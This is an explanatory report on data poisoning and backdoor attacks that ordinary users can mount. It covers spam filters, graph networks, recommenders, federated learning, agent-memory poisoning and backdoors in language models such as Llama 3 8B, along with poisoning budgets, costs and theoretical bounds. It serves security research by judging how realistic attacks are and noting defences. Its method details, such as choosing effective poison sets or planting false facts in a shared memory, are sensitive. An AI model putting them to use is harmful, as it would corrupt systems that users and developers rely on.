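# Data poisoning and backdoor attacks by ordinary users: threat models, attack budgets and their realism

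## What an ordinary user can change in a training set

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Some attacks require stolen credentials or a job at the company that trains the model, but others require only an account, because many models learn from web pages, emails, posts, ratings, clicks and links between accounts that the public supplies. An ordinary-user attacker is someone who does only what a service lets any user do, with one account or many.

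### The spam filter

A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. That attack targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms. A case closer to the ordinary user is *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008), which describes an attack on SpamBayes, a spam filter with over 700,000 downloads.

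SpamBayes learns from mail labelled as spam or legitimate. Nelson and colleagues imagined an organisation that retrains the filter periodically, say every week, on all the mail its staff receive. Anyone who can email the staff can then add a message to the training set. The sender chooses the body of the message but has little control over the headers and none over the label, which for attack mail is spam.

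The attack uses that fixed label. For each word, the filter computes *s*, the share of spam messages that contain the word, and *h*, the share of legitimate messages that contain it. The word's raw score is *s* / (*s* + *h*), which is 0 for a word seen only in legitimate mail and 1 for a word seen only in spam. Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a rare word appears in ten of the legitimate messages and no spam. Adding 101 spam messages that all contain the word raises its score from 0 to about 0.91, so it becomes evidence of spam. A more common word, found in 100 legitimate messages, goes from 0 to about 0.50. SpamBayes ignores words between 0.4 and 0.6 when it scores a message, so that word no longer counts as evidence that a message is legitimate.

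An attacker who knows only the victim's language can therefore fill the attack mails with a dictionary. When 101 mails built from a list of 90,000 words used in Usenet discussion groups were included in a training set of 10,000, or about 1% of it, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues judge that most users would gain nothing from the filter at that point. They also point out that the 1% figure understates the amount of text the attacker added, because each mail was so long. At 204 mails, or 2% of the messages, the Usenet version held about 6.4 times as many words as the whole original dataset.

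The paper's other attack, called focused, tries to stop one particular message from arriving, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses some of the message's words and sends spam that contains them. With 300 attack emails against an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words changed the classification of 60% of the 20 targets. The 60% is a rough figure because there were so few targets. (The paper gives 300 emails as 16% of the inbox, but it is 6%.)

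The experiment used a research corpus built from Enron's email, not a working mail system, and nobody looked through the training mail for oddities. A simple defence is for the filter's owner to train a small filter with and without each new message and discard messages that clearly worsen its performance. In a preliminary trial, this caught every dictionary mail and flagged no ordinary spam. It could not detect the focused mails, which affect only how the filter treats a message that has not yet arrived.

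### Goals and backdoors

The dictionary attack is an indiscriminate, or availability, attack because it lowers overall accuracy. The focused attack is targeted, so it changes the output for one chosen case and leaves the rest mostly unchanged. Subpopulation attacks fall between the two and affect a group, such as all the users of one region. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, by Suya, Zhang and colleagues, describes subpopulation and targeted attacks as closer to what a real attacker would often want.

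Another goal of poisoning is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a word, a pattern of features, or a group of nodes attached to the victim in a graph. NIST traces the idea to a 2017 experiment in which the attackers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The trained model then assigned any image with the patch to that class and classified images without it as before.

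The attacker's goal affects how long an attack is likely to survive. An indiscriminate attack shows up in the performance figures that a developer already watches, whereas a targeted attack or a backdoor may barely change them. However, a backdoor requires the attacker to act twice, once to get poison into the training data and again to put the trigger into a live input. Someone who can post to a forum that a model learns from, but can't influence what other people type into the model, may have no way to activate the backdoor.

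### The four parts of a threat model

A study's threat model specifies its attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and budget. The poisoning budget is the amount of data that the attacker may add or change, given as a count or as a share of the training set. In the dictionary attack, the attacker aims to make the spam filter useless, knows the language of the victim's mail, can write message bodies that the filter will learn as spam, and has a budget of 101 messages.

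NIST classifies attackers by how much they know. White-box attackers know everything, including the training data and the model, while black-box attackers know little or nothing beyond the interface open to any user. Gray-box attackers fall in between. Researchers use these terms loosely. For example, NIST classifies the SpamBayes attack as white-box, although an attacker can carry out the basic dictionary version without seeing the filter or anyone's mail.

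Loose terms can also make an attacker sound more limited than it is, and this matters more. Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026), in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, call their attacker black-box because it cannot see the target model's architecture or settings. But the attacker has the clean training graph and its labels, and trains a model on them to decide where to attack. Few users of a social network could do the same. *Trust-But-Verify* (2026) uses "black-box" for an attacker much closer to a real user, who sees neither the graph's structure nor the model, only the published rules by which users submit their data.

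In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker trains a surrogate model, a stand-in for a target that they cannot inspect. They design poison that fools the surrogate and hope that it will fool the target as well. But the surrogate needs training data, and data that resembles the target's training set is probably harder for an ordinary user to find than the computing power to train it.

An ordinary user usually cannot set or change training labels. A poisoning attack carried out under this limit, such as the SpamBayes attacks, is called a clean-label attack. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but the file's label comes from antivirus signatures or some other outside process.

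Researchers disagree about whether users of a social network can set labels. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* that they can. Systems that detect malicious accounts take many of their labels from user reports, so an attacker only has to file reports. Zhang and colleagues, who also include Enyan Dai, call label changes impractical in many settings because experts working for the dataset's owner often do the labelling. They cite Twitter's fake-account labels, which are stored in a protected back-end.

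Both can be right about different services, depending on whether a report goes straight into training or passes a moderator first. The labels available to users also favour the sceptics. A report button lets a user label somebody else's account as bad, but for most purposes a fraudster would need to label an account as good, and services rarely offer a button for that.

A backdoor is considerably weaker when the attacker cannot control the labels. Zhang and colleagues adapted three established graph backdoors to this clean-label setting and tested them, along with a fourth attack built for it, on a graph of citations between medical papers. With 100 poisoned nodes, the attacks succeeded in 22% to 71% of cases, and tripling the number of nodes changed each result by less than one percentage point. The attacks are weak because the attacker can put triggers only on nodes that truly belong to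 the target class, and the model can classify those nodes correctly from their ordinary neighbours without learning the trigger. Zhang and colleagues' own method, which designs the trigger so that the model comes to rely on it, reached about 97% on the same graph, but it requires the surrogate and the training graph just described.

Many recent studies still assume that the attacker can set labels. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026), a study of defences, assumes an attacker who attaches triggers to training nodes and assigns them the target label. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025) makes the same assumption and also lets the attacker see part of the training data. Success rates from such studies do not apply to an attacker who has only a user account.

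### What users control on four kinds of system

The table describes the usual position of a user without special access. Services differ, and some entries depend on a single design choice, such as whether a platform shows ratings publicly.

| System | Create accounts | Set own features | Add edges or content | Set labels | Alter other people's data | See the training set | See the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
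| Social or transaction graph | Yes, until the service suspends them | Yes: profile and own activity | Yes, though some links need the other side's consent | Rarely; user reports may count | No | Only what is public | No; at most its decisions |
| Recommender | Yes | Yes: own history of ratings and clicks | Yes: ratings, reviews, clicks | Own ratings, which are what the model learns to predict | No | Partly, where ratings are public | No; only its recommendations |
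| Chatbot that learns from ratings | Yes | Own prompts | Prompts and ratings | Yes, for answers the user receives | No | No | Usually only its answers |
| Model trained on the public web | Often unnecessary | Own pages | Yes: pages, posts, comments | No separate label; the text itself is what the model learns to predict | Only on sites open to editing | Partly: the web is readable, the developer's selection often is not | Only if the developer publishes it |

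The label column varies most from row to row. In a recommender or a chatbot that learns from ratings, the user's rating is the training signal, so the clean-label restriction that graph attackers face hardly applies. The chatbot user, however, can only approve or disapprove of answers the model writes. An attacker who publishes on the web writes the whole training example but cannot control whether the developer's filters keep it.

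For graphs, researchers most often give the attacker fake accounts. *VertexSerum* (2023) notes that social network users can create fake accounts or edit a profile, and that these changes reach the model because the operator has to retrain it frequently. In *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Dynamic Graphs* (2026), the attacker buys accounts cheaply or takes over devices with malware. Only buying accounts is close to what an ordinary user could do. The study also allows for the service detecting and suspending some of the accounts, so the attacker's set of accounts changes from one period to the next. *Devil's Hand* (2025) lets the attacker choose each fake account's data freely but, for realism, permits only one malicious link to each target.

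Dai and colleagues call it impractical to change the links and attributes of existing accounts, since the attacker does not control them. This is why researchers are interested in node injection, which adds new nodes with chosen features and edges to a graph without changing the existing ones. The survey *Safety in Graph Machine Learning* (2024) distinguishes node injection from attacks that flip edges between existing nodes. Node injection is the closest formal match to signing up and connecting to people, but how well it matches depends on the platform. Some networks let anyone follow anyone, while others create a link only after the other person accepts it.

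A new account can change how a graph neural network classifies another account, because the network classifies each node from its own features and those of its neighbours. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes how each layer combines a node's current representation with those of its neighbours and passes the result on. After two layers a node's representation reflects accounts up to two links away, and after *k* layers, up to *k* links away. In one common design, this combination is close to an average. Suppose that a single feature measures how suspicious an account looks, that the model flags an account when the average over it and its neighbours is above 0.5, and that the victim and both of its neighbours have a value of 0. An attacker opens an account with a value of 4 and links it to the victim. The average over the four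 accounts is now 1, so the model flags the victim, although the victim's own value has not changed. If the victim had 98 neighbours with a value of 0 before the attack, the average would be only 0.04 and the attack would fail. Real models use many features and learn their weights from data, but the new account's features still become part of the victim's input.

In that example, the attacker changed an input but not the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Poisoning begins when the operator retrains on the graph with the fake account in it. Researchers do not always keep to this distinction. In *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2022) attached a single new node to a target and made the model assign the target to a class of their choice almost 100% of the time. They describe attaching the node as a user-level action, like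 uploading a paper to a citation network. But their method involves no retraining, so it is not data poisoning in the sense used here. The attacker also has to read the model's weights to work out the new node's features, so an ordinary user might be able to add the node but generally could not design it.

### Attackers with more access than a user

A data supplier provides all or much of a dataset to whoever trains the model. *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies graphs with several types of node and edge, and its attacker is both a supplier and a user. To activate the backdoor, the attacker does only what a regular user can do: create accounts, edit profiles and make connections. At training time, however, the same attacker is a "malicious data provider" who may contribute up to the entire dataset, so the attack is user-level only at the activation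 stage.

Some suppliers are closer to ordinary users than others. In *Trojaning the Alignment* (2026), the attacker poisons a public graph of a kind that communities often maintain, and the victim assigns the labels later, which makes the attack clean-label. A volunteer contributor might be able to poison such a graph. But the attack also tampers with a text encoder, a ready-made component that turns text into numbers for the model, and the attacker must be the one who distributes it.

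An insider, or an intruder with the same access, can interfere with records as the operator collects them. *BinarizedAttack* (2021) places its attacker between the data collector and the outside world. When the collector asks whether two people are connected, the attacker can falsify the answer, up to a fixed number of times and anywhere in the graph. The attacker can even delete links between two other people, which no user account allows. The paper presents this as a worst case.

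An attacker who controls training does not need to hide poisoned data from the model's trainer. *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (2025) considers an attacker who trains a general-purpose graph model with a backdoor and releases it for others to build on. Here too, activating the backdoor looks like user activity. The examples are dummy papers that cite a target paper to change its ranking, and fake shop accounts that manipulate recommendations.

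Results from these stronger attackers are still useful, mainly as upper limits on what a user could do. If an attack fails for someone who can rewrite any edge in the graph, it should also fail for a user who can make only some of those changes. An attack that succeeds with full access may still fail for that user.

### Training and retrieval

Many current systems search a store of documents, web pages or saved notes before they answer, and place the most relevant passages in the model's input for it to use in its reply. An attacker who plants text in that store can change the reply without changing the model's weights.

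The title of *ShadowMerge* (2026) calls it a poisoning attack, but the attack alters an AI agent's memory rather than its training data. Several users share this memory, which is stored as a graph of facts. The attacker has a regular account and sends an ordinary message, subject to the same safety checks and rate limits as everyone else's. The agent extracts a false relation from the message and stores it. When another user later asks a related question, the agent retrieves the relation as evidence, and the model answers accordingly. The attacker has only an ordinary user's access and cannot retrain the model, and the study explicitly excludes training-time poisoning.

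Text planted in a retrieval store can affect answers as soon as the system has indexed it, but only for questions that cause the system to retrieve it. Deleting the text ends the effect, unless the system has copied it elsewhere. Poison in a training set has no effect until the next training run. The model's weights then encode its effect, so deleting the source document does not remove it. A single web page can serve both attacks if a chatbot retrieves it now and a developer's crawler collects it to train a later model. To tell which attack caused an odd answer, an investigator can switch retrieval off, clear the saved memory and ask the same question again. If the answer persists, the retrieved text was not its only source, and the training data may be a cause.

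## How poisoning budgets are counted and attacks compared

The same poisoning budget can look small or large depending on the unit. For example, the dictionary attack on SpamBayes made up a small share of the messages but a large share of the words. Poisoning studies often report only a percentage, which can make attacks of very different sizes look alike.

### Units of budget

The two most common units for poisoning budgets are the poison count and the poison rate, though neither covers everything an attacker needs. The poison count is the number of poisoned nodes, profiles, ratings or documents, and the poison rate is that count divided by the size of the training set.

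| Unit | What it measures | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Poison count | Poisoned nodes, profiles, ratings or documents | The length of each one, and the amount of clean data around it |
| Poison rate | Poison count as a share of the training set | The absolute amount of work |
| Edges per added node | Links that each fake account makes | Whether the other side has to accept them |
| Size of change per example | How far the attacker alters each item, such as 8 brightness levels out of 255 for each pixel | Whether a filter or moderator would notice |
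| Accounts needed | Accounts that must be active to place the poison | Extra accounts to replace suspended ones |
| Queries | Inputs that the attacker sends to the target model to study its answers | Daily limits on use |
| Computing time | Hours of computing to design the poison | The skill and data that the design requires |

Some of these units convert into one another. An attacker who wants to add 1,000 fake ratings and can enter 20 per account without standing out needs 50 accounts. If the service suspends half of all fake accounts before the next training run, the attacker has to open 100. On a graph, 27 new nodes can connect to at most 27 existing nodes if each has one edge, or 2,700 if each has 100.

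The limit on the size of each change comes mostly from research on images, where the attacker edits an existing picture and wants it to look unchanged. It suits attacks by ordinary users less well, because someone who opens an account creates the whole profile. A limit on how unusual the profile may look would serve a similar purpose.

Attacks with the same poison count can take very different amounts of computing time. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that a single attack on an image classifier took 40 seconds with one method, 100 seconds with another and more than an hour with a third. They left out the slowest method because their experiments needed thousands of attacks.

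### What a percentage hides

Cora, a small graph of citations between research papers that is often used to study graph attacks, has 2,708 nodes. A 1% poison rate is 27 nodes, and one person could open 27 accounts by hand. On a platform with a billion accounts, 1% is 10 million, so a successful attack on Cora at a 1% rate is no evidence that an ordinary user could attack the platform at the same rate. Twenty-seven accounts would be 0.0000027% of the platform's total, and whether so few would have any effect is a separate question.

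The percentage also depends on the denominator. If only 270 of Cora's nodes had labels, the same 27 nodes would be 1% of the graph and 10% of the labelled examples. Some attackers replace existing examples, while others add new ones. An attacker who adds poisoned examples to a clean set of *n* needs *rn* / (1 − *r*) of them to make up a share *r* of the final training set. That is just over 1% of *n* for a 1% share, a quarter of *n* for a 20% share, and as many as the clean examples for a 50% share.

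Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, tested directly whether the percentage is a sound basis for comparison. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and four published attacks that alter training images but leave the labels alone:

- Feature collision alters images so that the model represents them internally in almost the same way as one target image. A model that learns the label of the altered images then tends to give that label to the target as well.
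- Convex polytope surrounds the target's internal representation with those of several altered images.
- The clean-label backdoor makes images harder to recognise by their normal content and adds a small patch, so the model comes to rely on the patch.
- The hidden-trigger backdoor makes images resemble patched ones internally, so the patch itself never appears in the training data.

They held the poison rate at 1% and enlarged the training set from 500 images to 50,000, which raised the number of poisoned images from 5 to 500. Schwarzschild and colleagues obtained these success rates:

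| Attack | 5 poisoned of 500 | 50 of 5,000 | 500 of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 46% | 63% | 78% |
| Convex polytope | 100% | 88% | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 6% | 10% | 92% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26% | 50% | 53% |

Convex polytope always worked on the smallest training set, where the clean-label backdoor almost never did, but it was the least successful of the four attacks on the largest, where the clean-label backdoor was the most successful. Each attack kept its original test conditions, so the table can't be used to rank them. But when Schwarzschild and colleagues tested all four in the same setting, success still rose and fell across training set sizes with no steady trend. They concluded that a fixed percentage does not allow a fair comparison between attacks tested on datasets of different sizes.

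The number of poisoned samples is not enough on its own to compare attacks, since the convex polytope attack did worse with 500 poisoned images than with 5. In experiments on language models, however, about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size tested, even though the poison rate fell as the training sets grew. A study should report both the number of poisoned samples and the training set size, so that readers do not have to assume that either one determines success.

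### The same attacks under common conditions

Schwarzschild and colleagues also examined how much each attack's reported success depended on its original test conditions. They first recreated those conditions as closely as they could, with 100 trials and random targets. Feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials, convex polytope in 88%, the clean-label backdoor in 86% and the hidden-trigger backdoor in 69%. They then changed the conditions one at a time.

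The attacks were much less successful under ordinary training practices. When the victim used the most common training algorithm and randomly cropped and flipped the images, as developers routinely do, the success rate fell to 51% for feature collision, 11% for the hidden-trigger backdoor and 1% for the clean-label backdoor. For convex polytope, it fell to 12% in the detailed results, though the main text gives 19%.

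Three of the attacks also depended on knowing the victim's model. When the victim's model differed from the one used to design the poison, feature collision succeeded 4% of the time, convex polytope 16% and the hidden-trigger backdoor 2%. The clean-label backdoor's 86% already came from a test of this kind. Mirroring the target image cut feature collision's success rate to 7%. This matters for anyone who hopes to protect a physical object, such as a car, because the camera will not take the exact picture that the attacker prepared for. But convex polytope's success rate rose to 100% when the victim started from a model trained on a separate set of images.

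For a common benchmark, they added two newer attacks, Witches' Brew and Bullseye Polytope, gave every attack the same targets, starting images and models, and let each change a pixel by at most 8 brightness levels. With 500 poisoned images among 50,000 and a model trained from scratch, Witches' Brew succeeded 26% of the time and the other five attacks less than 3%. On a second dataset, TinyImageNet, with only 250 poisoned images, Witches' Brew succeeded 32% of the time and Bullseye Polytope 44%, though that test had just 25 trials.

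In a separate test, the victim retrained only the last layer of an existing model, on 2,500 images of which 25 were poisoned. Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time against a model the attacker knew and 8.5% of the time against unfamiliar ones. No attack exceeded 9.5% against the unfamiliar models. An ordinary user usually doesn't know the victim's model, so the lower figures are more relevant, but they still describe an attacker who made little effort. When the attacker designed feature collision on several surrogate models at once and had 250 poisoned images, it succeeded 69% of the time against an unfamiliar model, compared with 17% for the single-surrogate version.

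To estimate how much of a class one person could supply, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten class names and looked at the first 100 results. The largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of the 100 images for each class, so they regard 25 of the 250 images in a class as a large budget. In a dataset with 1,000 equally sized classes, even 10% of one class would be 0.01% of the whole, far below the rates in most of the studies they reviewed.

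### Malicious participants in federated learning

In federated learning, a company trains a shared model on data that stays on its users' devices. In each round, a server sends the current model to a small selection of devices, each device trains it briefly on local data, and the server averages the resulting changes. Google has used this method to train next-word prediction in Gboard, its phone keyboard. A user could try to poison such a model by producing bad data on their own phone.

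In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) estimated what share of participants an attacker could realistically control in a production system, considering only indiscriminate attacks. Earlier studies had assumed 20% to 50%. Gboard had about a billion installations, so even 25% would mean controlling 250 million devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic maximum at 0.1% for attackers who only supply bad data, and at 0.01% for attackers who break into the device and rewrite the update it sends.

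They estimated that each phone for the second kind of attack would cost about $25 to buy, not counting the work of breaking into it. At that price, 0.01% of a billion devices would cost $2.5 million, and 25% would cost more than $6 billion.

An ordinary user can supply bad data but not rewrite the app's updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that when 0.1% of participants supplied bad data and the server simply averaged all updates, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.4% on handwritten characters, from 86.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10, and from 85.4% to 85.3% on shopping records. Rewriting updates did more harm with a tenth as many participants, reducing accuracy on handwritten characters to 73.4%. They also found that capping how much data each device may contribute was a highly effective defence against bad data.

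The 0.1% and 0.01% limits are judgements based on surveys of the field and discussions with experts, not counts of compromised phones. Two of the four authors worked at Google. The limits also rest on the assumption that the company already blocks fake accounts on a large scale, and an attacker with many accounts would try to get around that blocking. The simulations had between 1,000 and 34,000 participants, so 0.1% was at most 34 participants.

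The poison rate is a more sensible unit here than for the image attacks because the server picks participants at random and averages their updates. On average, the share of malicious updates in a round therefore equals the share of malicious participants. A cautious reading of the experiments is that a handful of users could not noticeably lower the accuracy of a system like Gboard. The experiments did not cover backdoors or attacks on a single chosen case, which may work at a lower poison rate.

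### Easy targets and well-chosen poison

An average success rate can combine targets that are almost impossible to attack with others that are very easy. Xu and colleagues tried to make a model misclassify each of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of planes as each of the nine other classes. They used gradient matching, the technique behind Witches' Brew, with a 1% poison rate and eight trials per attack. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the 900 attacks succeeded in all eight trials and 17% succeeded in less than 40% of them.

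They attribute this to some images already being close to misclassification. To measure how close, they trained clean models from 100 random starting points and recorded how often each image was labeled correctly during training. For pictures of planes, attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 images most often labeled correctly (the hard targets) and 94% of the time on the 50 least often labeled correctly (the easy ones). The gap can be wider when the budget is small. For pictures of dogs, attacks with 500 poisoned images succeeded 96% of the time on hard targets and 99% on easy ones, but with 50 poisoned images the rates were 26% and 66%.

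The score is not reliable on every dataset. On TinyImageNet, the images that should have been easiest to attack were sometimes the hardest, perhaps because the models had not learned their classes well. Some targets are also easy only because the clean model already gives the attacker's answer. Xu and colleagues had to remove 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and wrong class from one analysis for this reason.

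Which success rate matters depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who has a hundred fraudulent accounts and is satisfied if any ten get past a detector can benefit from the easy cases, while one who wants to bury a particular competitor has to deal with that target, however difficult it is.

An attack's success can depend as much on which poisoned examples are used as on which target is chosen. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 8B on ordinary instructions plus a few poisoned ones. For each of three backdoors, they varied only the choice of poisoned examples, keeping the model, clean data, trigger, planted behaviour and poison count the same. Success ranged from 3% to 80%. For a backdoor that makes the model refuse ordinary requests, nine randomly chosen examples gave an average success rate of 20%, while nine chosen by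 their method gave 80%.

The SAILS method first trains the victim model on many different poison sets and measures the results. It uses these results to train a small model that predicts how well a new set will work. The small model ranks hundreds of thousands of possible sets, and the attacker tests only the most promising ones with real training runs. This works better than picking the individually strongest examples, because examples can duplicate or reinforce one another. In a smaller version of the refusal test, a step-by-step search achieved 0% success with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four, while four copies of the single best example achieved 0%.

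The search used about 1,500 short training runs. At three minutes each on a high-end graphics processor, these take 75 hours, and a handful of full-size runs add 40 minutes each. Muhamed and colleagues estimate that this much computing costs roughly $75 to $150. They call each training run a "query", though elsewhere in the field a query usually means one input sent to a finished model, which takes far less computing.

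An ordinary user could afford the computing but would struggle to get the access and control that the main experiments assume. The attacker in them can repeatedly train the victim's model on its clean data, and writes both the prompt and the answer in each poisoned example. Poison chosen for Llama carried over only partly to nine other models. It beat the best of ten random sets on six of them for two of the backdoors, and on four for the third. Muhamed and colleagues did not test their poison against active defences, but their result is still a good reason to distrust a defence tested only against randomly chosen poison. They recommend that studies state how much optimisation the attacker could do, as well as how many examples the attacker could add.

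### A fair comparison

To compare two attacks fairly, researchers need to run both on the same training data and targets, with the same training procedure and defences. Both attackers should know the same things about the victim and have the same number of trial runs to improve their poison. Researchers should also measure how often a model trained without poison gives the attacker's answer, so that they do not credit an attack with mistakes the clean model already makes.

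These conditions are easy to miss even when the headline settings match. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured 45% success for Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10 with a 1% poison rate and the common ResNet-18 network. Xu and colleagues obtained their 79% with the same technique, dataset, rate and network. One group chose targets at random and trained for 200 passes through the data, while the other attacked only planes and trained for 40 passes. Either difference might account for much of the gap.

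A single budget is not enough either. In the benchmark with 2,500 training images, Schwarzschild and colleagues varied the poison count against a model that the attacker knew:

| Poisoned images | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23% | 24% |
| 100 | 59% | 38% |
| 250 | 93% | 49% |

The attacks look equally effective at 50 images, but feature collision improves much more as poison is added. Linear interpolation between the measured points gives an estimate of about 88 images for feature collision to reach 50% success, while convex polytope was still just under 50% with 250. The number of images needed for a fixed success rate is easier to compare with what a real user could supply than the success rate at a budget the researchers chose.

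Researchers also have to repeat each test with different random seeds, which set the model's starting weights and the order of its training data. If an attack succeeds in a share *p* of *n* independent trials, the standard error of that success rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*). For a 50% success rate, that is 5 percentage points with 100 trials and 16 with ten. The original study of the hidden-trigger backdoor reported only ten trials on CIFAR-10, so a 20-point difference between that attack and another could easily have been due to chance.

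### From budget to cost

Once two attacks have reached the same success rate under the same conditions, their budgets can be turned into money:

cost = *F* + (*N* / *q*) × (*a* + *d* × *e*)

Here *N* is the number of fake accounts that must still exist when the operator trains the model, and *q* is the share that survives until then. Each account costs *a* and makes *d* edges at *e* each. *F* is the cost of computing and queries, which does not grow with the number of accounts. The formula assumes that the attacker pays for every account's edges before any accounts are suspended. For a recommender system, *d* would be the number of ratings per account and *e* the cost of each.

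In an invented example, two attacks on a social network work equally well. Attack A uses 100 accounts with 50 edges each, and attack B uses 300 accounts with 3 edges each. An account costs $0.30 and an edge $0.05, the service suspends nobody, and there are no computing costs. A's accounts cost $30 and its 5,000 edges $250, for a total of $280. B's accounts cost $90 and its 900 edges $45, for a total of $135. If a study counted only added nodes, A's budget would appear to be a third of B's, even though A costs about twice as much.

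The ranking depends on the prices. A becomes the cheaper attack if an edge costs less than about 1.5 cents, or if an account costs more than about $1.03. A is also $5 cheaper if B needs $150 of computing to choose its edges and A needs none. But if 50 new links in a short time look suspicious and the service suspends half of A's accounts, A's cost doubles to $560.

Account prices on real platforms vary widely, and many edges have no price. On a network where the other person has to accept a connection, the attacker's main burden may be the time spent and the requests that nobody answers.

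## What theory says about how much poison is needed

An experiment shows how well one attack works on one model. If the attack fails, a better one might still succeed with the same budget. A worst-case bound covers every attack within a stated budget, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

Some bounds guarantee that a particular training method keeps the error below a certain level whatever the attacker does. Others are impossibility results, which show that for any training method, some attacker and some source of data together push the error above a certain level. A certificate is a guarantee about a single prediction, for example that no change to nine training examples can alter it. Certified accuracy is the share of test cases for which the model's prediction is both correct and certified. A prediction without a certificate may still be safe, because the proof may be too weak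 to cover it.

A guarantee against a strong attacker also covers an ordinary user, but an impossibility result may not.

### The error on one chosen case

In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who wants a wrong answer on one case. Their example is a business that uses fake likes and comments to push its content to specific users. In the mathematical version, *N* training examples and one target example come from the same source. The attacker sees all of them, including the target's true label, and can alter up to a fraction η of the training examples. The learner trains on the altered set and predicts the target's label.

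The best excess error that any learner can guarantee is of the order of

min{√(*d*η), 1}

Excess error is how much more often the learner is wrong than the best rule in the class it chooses from. Here *d* is the VC dimension of that class, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can split some sets of three points in every way but no set of four. "Of the order of" means that the formula leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

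With *d* = 10 and η = 0.1%, for example, √(*d*η) is 0.1, or roughly ten percentage points of extra error. Hanneke and colleagues proved in 2022 that if some rule in the class fits the data perfectly, the extra error is only on the order of *d*η, which here is one percentage point. Collecting more data does not help if the attacker's share stays the same. Chornomaz and colleagues show that for any learner there is a single data source on which the attacker can force an error of this order at infinitely many training set sizes.

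The learner has to make some of its choices at random to reach the √(*d*η) rate. Hanneke and colleagues had shown that an attacker can push the error of any deterministic learner close to 100%, even by poisoning a share of the data as small as about 1/√*N*.

Suppose a learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and has to guess one more, and an attacker may alter 100 of those tosses. A deterministic learner might guess whichever side came up more often. The number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000, so an attacker who knows that the target toss is heads can nearly always give tails the majority. The learner is then wrong about 98% of the time, compared with 50% without poisoning.

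Now suppose the learner guesses heads with a probability that rises steadily from 0 when 40% of the tosses are heads to 1 when 60% are. Altering 100 tosses moves the share of heads by one percentage point and the probability by five, so the learner is wrong about 55% of the time. But it sometimes guesses tails for a coin that slightly favours heads. Chornomaz and colleagues generalise this idea to a learner that picks a rule at random, favouring rules that fit the data well. They also prove that a learner can get the same guarantee when the attacker sees its random numbers in advance.

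These formulas are of little use for large neural networks, whose VC dimension can run into the millions. At *d* = 1,000,000, the bound reaches its maximum of 1 once the attacker controls about one example in a million. Poisoning may do much less harm on real data than in the worst case.

### A threshold for changing the whole model

To ruin a model's overall accuracy, an attacker has to move its parameters, or weights, to values that work badly. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) asked in *Exploring the Limits of Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* which values an attacker can reach by adding data.

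Training settles on parameters *w* only if the gradient of the loss there is zero, meaning that no small change to *w* would improve the fit. Write *g*(μ) for the average gradient at *w* over the clean data, *g*(ν) for the average over the poison, and ε for the number of poisoned examples per clean example. The attacker needs

*g*(μ) + ε × *g*(ν) = 0

The poison therefore has to cancel the pull of the clean data. In logistic regression, a standard method for sorting examples into two classes, each poisoned example can supply only a limited pull along the direction of *w*. If *w* gives the example a score of *t*, which is positive when the classification matches the label, the pull is *t* / (1 + e^*t*), and this never exceeds about 0.28. The threshold is

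τ = ⟨*w*, *g*(μ)⟩ / 0.28

where the angle brackets denote the inner product, here the clean data's pull in the opposite direction. If ε is below τ, no poison of any design can produce *w*.

Suppose the attacker wants a model that misclassifies every clean example, each with a score of −0.1. The clean data's average pull is then about 0.053, so τ is about 0.19, or 19 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. To make the model confidently wrong, with a score of −2 on every example, the attacker needs more than 600 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. Lu and colleagues checked the threshold on a toy dataset of 200 points. Their attack cut accuracy from 100% to 0% only when ε reached τ.

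Least-squares regression, which fits a line to numbers, has no such threshold, because a single example with extreme enough values can shift the line as far as the attacker likes. This assumes that the service accepts any value, so a site that accepts only ratings from one to five stars avoids much of the danger.

The threshold may help explain why indiscriminate attacks on neural networks have been weak. Lu and colleagues cite an attack in which adding 3% poison lowered a handwritten-digit classifier's accuracy from 99% to 98%. A smaller change made directly to the parameters of the same kind of model lowered accuracy to 73%. An attacker limited to 3% poison may be unable to produce some damaging parameter values.

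Targeted attacks are less constrained. The gradient and τ are both zero at the parameters that clean training produces. If parameters very close to these misclassify the target, the attacker may need little poison to reach them.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

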